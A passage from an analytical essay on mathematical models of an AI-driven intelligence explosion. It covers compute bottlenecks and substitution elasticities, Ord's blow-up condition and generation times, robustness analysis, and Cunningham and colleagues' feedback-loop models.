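Past growth in compute can also distort the estimate of the return itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that researchers may get credit for gains that rising compute produced or made possible. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. If researchers do get too much credit, the return with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than estimates from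 historical data.

The same caution applies to the newer estimates that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above 1. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three areas. Chan and colleagues calculate from these averages that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck emerged.

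A λ of 1.40 is odd, because duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. An omitted input that grew alongside the researchers could explain it, but so could a poor count of researchers. Suppose the omitted input was experimental compute, that it grew exactly in step with researchers, so that 1.40 measures their joint effect, and that σ is 1. With a fixed stock of chips, growth then accelerates only if (1 − γ) × 1.40 exceeds 1.01, where γ is the weight on compute. This means γ must be below about 28%. Nobody outside the companies knows γ well enough to tell whether it is.

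### What the spending of AI companies reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used much more compute per employee. If companies minimize their costs, the strength of this response measures σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute. The slope is their estimate of σ.

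In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so researchers can substitute for compute quite easily. A second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the latest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as the models grow, so the same amount of compute allows fewer of them. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and for the latest model in the same proportion.

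The second version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates therefore support opposite conclusions about a takeoff on fixed hardware.

Whitfill and Wu also varied the sample and the calculations.

| Variant | σ, raw compute | σ, experiments near the largest scale |
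|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a σ of 0.89 makes compute and labour complements. The standard error is about 0.1, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 325 times its starting level, compared with 2 times for a σ of 0.5. How far σ is below 1 therefore greatly affects how much a takeoff could achieve before compute stopped it.

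The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Their estimates of σ would be the same under any constant ratio, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The second version is especially vulnerable because it is supposed to measure the effect of the number of full-scale experiments, and a constant ratio implies that this number never changes.

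Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. Even if the two sources define research differently, outsiders evidently know little about how companies divide their compute.

### Replies and evidence from 2026

The argument for a bottleneck is that ideas need to be tested at a large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports research in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at scale also needed the most compute to find and validate. If this holds generally, AI researchers limited to small experiments would miss the most valuable discoveries.

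Forethought answers that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also find design flaws before experiments start, stop experiments once the result is clear, or work on methods such as prompting that need little compute. Progress may continue with these workarounds but at a slower pace, as Eth and Davidson accept.

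Another reply, from a commenter on Davidson's post, is that neither compute nor research labour has become a hard limit, even though the amount of compute per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have. Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple formula, which uses raw compute, and moved towards a milder bottleneck. He thought it weaker against the version that uses experiments near the largest scale (*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*). The distinction is reasonable, because the largest training runs grew too, so the number of full-scale experiments a company could run may have changed much less than its stock of chips.

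More recent evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested AI systems as researchers. It measured how much a researcher with good judgement can achieve with a fixed amount of experimental compute. An AI system chose and interpreted experiments on eight research problems, and a separate coding agent, kept the same in every run, carried them out. Each run had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the benchmark.

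The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, this multiplier has doubled about every three months among the leading systems. Making an earlier system, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

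These results suggest that better research judgement could compensate for a low σ, because it has the same effect as more experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu's formula treats all research labour as equal in quality, so AI progress only adds more of it. In the made-up example with σ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in equally good researchers doubles research effort. If they also learn ten times as much from each hour of computing, research effort grows 19.8-fold, as it would if the supply of compute had grown tenfold.

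But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick, clear feedback on one chip, while the disputed bottleneck concerns experiments near the largest scale. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of two systems fell by half or more, although with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months without speeding up. A multiplier of 2.3 is also far too small to offset a thousandfold shortage.

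In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents given more powerful chips for the same research problems did not consistently improve, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design, not a lack of compute, holds these agents back. This doesn't rule out a compute bottleneck later. When inputs are complements, extra compute achieves little while good research labour is scarce, but compute can become the scarce input once the agents improve.

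The dispute is unsettled. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues judge Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

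These tests work better with large changes. In the made-up example, doubling the number of researchers would multiply research effort by 1.41 if σ is 1 and by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, the multiples would be 3.16 and 1.82, which are much easier to distinguish.

Companies could study a thousandfold imbalance without hiring anyone by giving a team a thousandth of its usual experimental compute. Under the formula, the team's research effort would fall to about 3% of normal if σ is 1 and 0.2% if σ is 0.5. A real team might have to stop running experiments at that level, which would help show how the formula fails.

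A modeller who cannot show that the bottleneck is negligible can say that the model leaves it out, without claiming that it is negligible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that its model covers only how AI labour substitutes for human labour, and does not describe when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

### Small omissions that add up

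Left-out factors that each pass the test separately may fail it together. Suppose a model omits ten factors, each of which would raise the result by 5%, and the modeller considers 5% negligible. If the effects multiply, the ten factors together would raise the result by 63%, since 1.05^10 is about 1.63. In the power-law model with r at 1.1, raising the pace constant k by 63% would bring the blow-up forward from ten years to about 6.1.

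The errors may partly cancel. If five factors raise the result by 5% each and the other five lower it by 5% each, the combined error is only about 1%. But a modeller who relies on cancellation needs some reason to expect it. If the modeller lists only bottlenecks, for instance, the errors will all be in the same direction.

Testing left-out factors one at a time is especially unreliable when a conclusion depends on a threshold. If the exponent r is 0.95 and ten left-out factors would each add 0.01, restoring any one of them leaves r below 1, so each looks irrelevant to whether growth is singular. Restoring all ten raises r to 1.05, and capability then becomes infinite in year 20 if k and the starting level are both 1.

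Testing factors separately can also be misleading when they interact strongly. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in either labour or compute alone doubles research effort. Increasing both a thousandfold multiplies it by a thousand, far more than the separate results would suggest.

A joint test therefore has to restore several factors in the same version of the model. Chan and colleagues discuss limited compute, limited data, tasks that are hard to automate and slow processes such as training runs, and weigh the evidence on each separately. Their evidence is consistent with the possibility that no single factor would stop an intelligence explosion but all of them together would. Workarounds can also combine. Better algorithms might reduce the compute needed for both experiments and training runs, so a joint test can also favour fast takeoff more than the separate tests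 do.

### When agreement between models is evidence

Often nobody knows how to model a left-out factor accurately. One response is to build several models that simplify it in different ways and look for results they share. The biologist Richard Levins defended this approach, now called *robustness analysis* by philosophers, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), with the slogan that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

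Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argued in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010) that much theoretical work in economics derives familiar results again with some assumptions changed, to learn whether they were artefacts of a simplification made for convenience. This is also a practical way to check a tractability assumption in a takeoff model when nobody can yet remove the assumption altogether.

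Levins's slogan applies only if the models are independent. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that when all the models are false, their agreement may reflect something they have in common rather than a fact about the world. For example, every power-law model with an exponent between 1.01 and 2 predicts singular growth, which shows that the prediction doesn't depend on the exact exponent. But all of these models ignore generation time, so their agreement is no evidence that the prediction would still hold if they included the time it takes to train each new system.

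The estimates of the return to research have the same weakness. Including image recognition, chess and language models tests whether the result is peculiar to one field. But computing power was growing in all of these fields, so they don't test whether the return would stay above 1 on a fixed stock of hardware. A single field in which compute had stagnated could be much more informative on that point than another field from the same decades.

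The rows in Whitfill and Wu's table that drop 2024 or use DeepMind alone still keep the ratio of research to training compute constant, so their agreement is not evidence that the ratio is right. Replacing raw compute with experiments near the largest scale changes the assumption about what the companies need, and reverses the conclusion. One such change is more informative about the bottleneck than any number of variants that keep the disputed assumption.

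## Stating the range in which a model holds

A modeller can test whether singular growth still occurs with a realistic generation time by putting the delay back into a power-law model. Suppose dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at t = 0. With instant feedback, A equals 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5 and infinite at t = 1. Suppose instead that each generation of AI takes 0.1 units of time to build, and that capability stays the same until the new system is ready. Each generation then raises capability from A to A + 0.1A². The numbers are made up, and a unit of time could be a year or a decade.

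| Time | Instant feedback | Generations of 0.01 | Generations of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | infinite | 30 | 6.1 |

If generations take 0.1, the instant-feedback model is 11% too high at t = 0.5, which may be accurate enough for estimating when capability will double. At t = 1, it predicts infinite capability when the level is 6.1. Shorter generations raise that level, but no fixed generation time above zero makes it infinite. Growth in steps can still be extremely fast. With generations of 0.1, capability passes 16,000 at t = 1.5 and 26 million at t = 1.6.

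Generation time is therefore negligible for one conclusion and not for another. A modeller who wants to keep the simpler equation can turn the failed negligibility claim into a domain assumption by finding where the omitted factor starts to matter, using the equation only up to that point, and withdrawing the conclusions that depend on anything beyond it. If the modeller can accept an error of about a tenth, the equation is usable until t = 0.5 with generations of 0.1, and until about t = 0.85 with generations of 0.01. The forecast that capability will double still holds in both cases, but the predicted date of infinite capability doesn't. The modeller should withdraw that date openly, to avoid the unnoticed retreat that Musgrave described.

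### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Even with instant feedback, accelerating growth doesn't have to be singular. In the power-law model it always is, since any r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. Write the equation more generally as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

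t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the *blow-up condition*, and if f(A) stays above zero as A increases, so that growth never stalls.

Ord's main example of accelerating growth that fails the blow-up condition is dA/dt = A log A, with log the natural logarithm. Under this equation, squaring A always takes 0.69 units of time, so A takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. No finite number of squarings makes A infinite, so A stays finite at every finite time. If A starts at 2, it is 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3. Ord calls growth that is faster than exponential but never singular *sub-singular*.

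An equation of this form could describe a group of A researchers whose individual productivity rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Ord credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with an earlier version of this argument. Ord admits that the case is delicate, because duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily slow growth to exponential or below.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how far he could weaken his own assumptions and still get a singularity. He began with what he called "maximal simplifying assumptions", that computer speed grows exponentially with the world's knowledge and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. These led to a singularity. Moravec thought the exponential link too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He found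 that a singularity still occurred when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when the two grew in proportion.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) locates more precisely the boundary between growth laws that produce a singularity and those that don't. If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be distant. The equation dA/dt = A(1 + log A) produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but squaring the bracketed term produces one again.

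Over a limited range, however, sub-singular growth can be much faster than singular growth. Compare Moravec's equation, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), with the power law dA/dt = A^1.1, starting both at 1. After three years, capability is 194 million under Moravec's equation and 35 under the power law. The power law gives faster growth at a given level of A only once A exceeds about five quadrillion. Capability under the power law becomes infinite in year ten, as before, but it overtakes the other curve only an immeasurably small fraction of a second earlier. Somebody preparing for the first thousandfold increase would need to know the speed of growth and could ignore whether it is singular.

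### When generations get shorter

The stepped example assumed a fixed generation time, but better AI may also shorten the generations. In Ord's model, the nth trip round the feedback loop takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to capability. He calls this a *time-embedded difference equation*. The difference equation gives each capability level in terms of the previous one, and the times Tₙ determine when each level is reached.

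Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed the starting level plus that total. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and capability passes every level by then.

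Generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The condition on gains is much easier to meet, because adding the same amount in every generation is enough. Larger gains can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the non-singular case, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In the singular case, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. The classification is a poor guide to growth over any finite period. If both processes start at 1, four generations take about 2.1 units of time in each case, by which point the non-singular process has reached a number with 620 digits and the singular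 one has reached 3.1. The singular process becomes infinite at about t = 100.6, but one unit of time earlier its level is still below 500.

The theorem is exact, but it classifies growth by what happens over an unlimited range. Ord hopes the division between singular and sub-singular growth will still be useful in practice, but notes that this isn't guaranteed. The division is most useful for rejecting forecasts of infinity. The size of the gains and the length of the generations are more informative for comparing two finite forecasts.

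### Solomonoff's model with and without a shortest generation

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more realistic model of shrinking generation times. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, and each doubling adds more speed than the last, so speed becomes infinite at year four.

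Suppose instead that no generation of computers can take less than three months, because people still have to manufacture the chips. The doublings then finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so speed at year four is 32 times its starting level.

| Shortest possible generation | Speed at year four |
|---|---|
| no limit | infinite |
| one day | 2,048 |
| one month | 64 |
| three months | 32 |

If no generation can be shorter than three months, the original model is exactly right until three years and nine months, when speed is 16 times its starting level. The range in which it holds therefore depends on a limit that doesn't appear in its equations. After that point, speed grows 16-fold a year, and a millionfold increase comes after seven years and nine months, while the original model puts it just before year four. Halving the shortest generation adds only about one more doubling by year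 four.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) used a more detailed version and restricted its conclusions himself. He modeled the size of the computer science community, counting AI systems as well as people. The community grows as people spend money on AI machines, and the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. The cost halves every four years when the community is at its original size, and every two years when it is twice that size. If yearly spending is a tenth of what it would initially cost to match the human community, the modeled community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years.

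Solomonoff wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. He therefore dropped the infinity and concluded only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

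The weaker conclusion also falls outside the safe range. In Solomonoff's equations, the community reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity, when the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. No industry could replace its chips that quickly. If each halving takes at least a year, the community grows only about 17-fold in the 11 years. But it reaches 100-fold growth less than three years later, so the forecast was modestly too early and might still be useful.

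### Testing Ord's own simplifications

The model that replaced instant feedback is also idealized. In a large AI company, hundreds of projects finish at different times, so improvements arrive almost continuously rather than in steps. Ord describes an alternative in which growth is smooth but the rate of improvement depends on capability one generation ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With f(A) = A², a delay T of 0.1, and A equal to 1 up to t = 0, this equation gives about 1.7 at t = 0.5 and 4.3 at t = 1. The stepped version gave 1.8 and 6.1. The difference matters for forecasting the level at t = 1, but capability stays finite in both versions. With a fixed delay, growth over the next 0.1 units of time depends only on levels already reached, which are all finite. The simplification to discrete steps therefore doesn't affect Ord's conclusion that singular growth needs generation times to approach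 zero.

The smooth version also makes clear that generation time is the length of a project, not the time between finished projects. If a company starts a three-month project every day, it will eventually finish one every day. But each project began with the tools available three months before it finished, so the generation time is three months rather than one day.

Ord's equations follow one loop, whereas real AI development has several running in parallel. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, since it requires only training new models, and chip production has the longest, since it requires building new factories. Ord himself mentions loops that take seconds, such as rewriting an AI system's scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes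 its work), and loops that take decades, such as developing a new technology for printing chips.

If there are finitely many loops and each has a shortest possible duration, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period, so growth still can't be singular. But parallel loops can greatly change the speed of growth. Suppose a company releases a model every six months that is 50% more capable than the last. It also improves the scaffold every week, but these improvements add only 21% in total to each model's capability. Capability then grows about elevenfold in two years, compared with fivefold without them. If every weekly change added 10% instead, those changes alone would raise capability about 20,000-fold in the same two years.

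A single generation time is therefore a reasonable simplification only if the short loops soon stop producing gains. Ord expects them to. A scaffold is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and he finds it very unlikely that a fixed model could keep improving by redesigning its own scaffold. Both this and his view that generation times cannot come arbitrarily close to zero are judgements about AI systems, which the theorem neither supports nor contradicts. Eth and Davidson, who considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, also didn't suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

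If there are limits to how short generations can get and how high capability can go, growth in Ord's model probably passes through four stages. It starts out exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. AI then shortens the generations, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at the start, assuming that each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. Models of accelerating growth apply only while the generations are getting shorter, which might be a brief period that covers a large part of the total gain.

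### Efficiency, intelligence and the choice of measure

Readers can also take a model outside its range by replacing the quantity in its equation with another one. Ord regards a model in which A stands for efficiency as a kind of lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. But he says there is still no model of an intelligence explosion in the literal sense.

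A forecast of unlimited efficiency can't establish that AI would surpass people at everything. Ord doubts that today's designs and training methods would succeed at every intellectual task, even with unlimited compute. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Where nobody can reliably score the results, performance might level off no matter how much compute was available.

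Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. One of Ord's examples is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month, the average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. The curve is a hyperbola, like the solution of dA/dt = A², but in month ten accuracy only rises from 99% to 100%.

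Ord thinks that a widely used measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The research organization METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's test, but it could still be poor at learning from few examples, for instance, or at having original ideas.

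Many other changes of measure don't affect whether growth is singular. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. But they can affect whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth in A is linear growth in log A. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for chess players. Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a player of fixed strength, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially.

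### Extrapolating over many orders of magnitude

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that takeoff theories claim to hold over too wide a range. He criticizes the view that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human in a sustained period of accelerating growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes that growth would stay so fast for so long.

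Thorstad uses world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or faster for much of that time. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The early data were accurate but came from before the limits on growth took effect.

Thorstad finds a similar mistake in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who claimed that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed out that a relatively small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about one moment, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that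 nobody can infer from it what will happen after many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find, and even a mild increase in difficulty becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds. Physical limits and scarce resources may also stop growth. A single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Similarly, if a tenth of a 90-day generation can't be shortened, a generation can never take less than nine days, which is enough to prevent singular growth.

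Thorstad also gives a weaker reason. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. For chess and Go he relies on Elo ratings, so Ord's point about logarithms applies, and the improvements would look exponential on another reasonable scale. The other fields don't use Elo ratings, but anyone who draws this conclusion from their scores still has to explain why those scores are the right scale for intelligence.

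Defenders of takeoff models can reply that growth need not continue for ever. As Ord points out, a model that holds only for a short time may still cover an enormous range of capability. Suppose we add a ceiling of 1,000 to the earlier example, so that dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000). Capability at t = 1 is then about 184 instead of infinite, but the ceiling barely delays hundredfold growth, moving the time at which capability reaches 100 from t = 0.990 to t = 0.995.

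The reply succeeds against anyone who rejects a takeoff model merely because growth has to stop somewhere. It doesn't answer Thorstad's demand for evidence, because the example assumed a ceiling of 1,000. With a ceiling of 3, capability would never reach 10. Ord lists many possible ceilings, and some could be low. The best possible neural network might be far below the most intelligent system the same computing power could support. AI systems might lack training data for important skills, or the first system to start improving itself might have flaws it can't overcome. People who assume that an intelligence explosion would end in perfect rationality are in effect assuming that none of these limits comes first.

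Whether Nick Bostrom's model of a takeoff holds depends on how much of the growth it is meant to cover. In the model as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and is infinite at 18 months. The thousandfold increase comes only about three days before the infinity. If training a new system takes even a month, the model fails well before either point. It could still be right about the first doubling, but Bostrom's critics and supporters are mostly interested in what comes later.

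Ord agrees with Thorstad that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will explode. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so finding that r is above 1 today is only limited evidence for an explosion. A slowdown today also doesn't rule out later acceleration. For example, growth with scarce experimental compute slowed for almost four years before speeding up. More points on the capability curve will help less than direct evidence about the limits, such as how short a training run can be. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

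According to a summary by the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, Ord thinks on the evidence so far that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't regard slower growth as safe. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, and companies and governments would have little time to respond.

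### Predictions that lead outside the domain

Sometimes a model's own results show that it will stop working. With dA/dt = A², doubling from level A takes 1/(2A) units of time, so the doubling time falls to 0.1 when A reaches 5. If a generation also takes 0.1, then above that level the model predicts that capability doubles before anyone has finished building the next system, and eventually several times within one generation. Every singular model with instant feedback reaches such a point if generations have a minimum length, and models that predict faster growth reach it sooner.

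Fixed compute, by contrast, is more plausible in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. A model that assumes both fixed compute and instant feedback therefore applies only to a takeoff too fast for companies to build new data centres but slow enough to fit many generations. In the earlier made-up case with r = 1.1 and k = 20 a year, the takeoff lasts six months. If each generation takes three months, only two fit, and capability reaches about 42. If each takes a week, 26 fit, and the smooth curve remains a good approximation for longer. Each assumption may hold for a reasonable range of takeoffs even if hardly any takeoff satisfies both.

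A takeoff model that leaves out governments and public opinion holds only until people respond to the growth or to the forecast. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase in a month, and pauses when AI reaches certain levels, as possible responses to the dangers of recursive self-improvement. If governments adopted such rules, rapid growth would trigger restrictions that slow it down. Solomonoff warned that publishing a prediction can bring about conditions that make it false, and that some questions may have no public prediction that would come true.

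## Relaxing assumptions one step at a time

A false assumption can be worth making if it helps researchers build a better model. In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, the philosopher Wimsatt describes twelve ways this happens. A false first model may isolate one mechanism, provide a baseline for comparison, or have errors that show what is missing.

### How a false model helped to map genes

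One of Wimsatt's cases, an early map of the genes on a fruit fly chromosome, involves all three uses. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments, and this exchange, called a crossover, can separate two genes. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant assumed that how often crossovers separate two genes is proportional to the distance between them. If B lies between A and C, and crossovers separate A from B in 5% of cases and B from C in 10%, they should separate A from C in 15%.

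The model isolated the effect of distance and gave a baseline for every pair of genes. Genes close together fitted the baseline well, but genes far apart were separated less often than the model predicted, and the shortfall grew with distance. This happens because a second crossover between the same two genes puts them back together, so the count misses both crossovers. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane calculated the size of this effect for crossovers that occur at random. His formula gives 4.8% at a distance where the simple model predicts separation in 5% of cases, and 32% where the simple model predicts 50%.

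The assumption that crossovers occur at random was an idealization too. Sturtevant had already noticed that double crossovers were rarer than expected by chance, and inferred that one crossover prevents another nearby.

Wimsatt concludes that researchers can learn from a false model if they can trace its errors to particular assumptions. They can then replace those assumptions and keep the rest. This is difficult if the model's parameters have been adjusted to fit the data, because the adjustments hide the errors. He also warns that modellers who study a system through its parts tend to add detail about the parts, even when the errors come from the system's surroundings. A takeoff theorist could likewise spend years refining an equation for research when the errors come from an unrealistic assumption about investors or governments.

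### Adding AI to the research equation

Cunningham and colleagues relax the assumptions of a simple takeoff model in a series of six models. They draw each model as a graph in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first is an input to the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the simpler models, growth shows *self-sustaining acceleration* if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. This total plays the same role as the exponent r in the power-law model.

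The first model applies Jones's research equation to AI, with algorithmic efficiency as the technology. Efficiency rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. For example, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The number of researchers is fixed, and all of them are human. The only feedback loop is the effect of efficiency on its own further improvement, with elasticity a (1 − β in Jones's notation). Acceleration requires a to be above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find that this loop is too weak to cause acceleration on its own.

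The second model drops the assumption that AI does none of the research. Efficiency and a fixed amount of training compute now determine AI capability, and capability helps to improve efficiency. If b is the elasticity of research progress with respect to capability, and c is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, the condition becomes

a + bc > 1

Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.9 and c is 1 (these and the other elasticities in the worked examples are made up). The total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so growth accelerates. Without AI's contribution, the total would be 0.2.

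Unlike the power-law model, this one doesn't need a formula for how people and AI systems combine in research. Cunningham and colleagues think that nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough to write such a formula, but that the elasticity may still be measurable. But elasticities can change, so meeting the condition today doesn't guarantee acceleration next year.

The third model gives one reason why they might change. It drops the assumption that research needs only people and capable AI by adding compute, both for experiments and for running the AI researchers. It also adds data as an input to capability. None of this creates a new loop, so the condition is still a + bc > 1. But b can now fall if one of these inputs, or human judgement, becomes scarce. If b falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the total drops from 1.1 to 0.9, and growth no longer accelerates. It is unclear from the evidence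 on experimental compute whether such a large fall is likely.

### Splitting capability in two

The first three models each use one number for capability. The fourth divides it into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so it replaces the single capability number in the condition for efficiency to accelerate.

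Broad capability has a condition of its own. Its growth rate equals the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency. If that elasticity falls as algorithms improve, broad capability can slow down while efficiency speeds up. Broad capability accelerates only if

a + bc + s > 1

Here c refers to narrow capability, and s is the *superelasticity*, the percentage change in the broad elasticity when efficiency rises by 1%. If a + bc is 1.1 and s is −0.2, their sum is 0.9. In the table, both kinds of capability start at 1 and initially grow at 1 per year.

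| Made-up example | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow capability | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |
| Broad capability | 2.6 | 43 | 141 | 148 |

The growth rate of broad capability falls steadily, reaching half its initial value in year five and zero in year ten, when narrow capability becomes infinite.

Cunningham and colleagues find a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, while a shortage of data could hold back progress on practical tasks. They admit that dividing tasks cleanly into these two kinds is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It might also spread to other tasks if, for example, an AI system optimizing only for benchmark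 scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

### AI that improves only some algorithms

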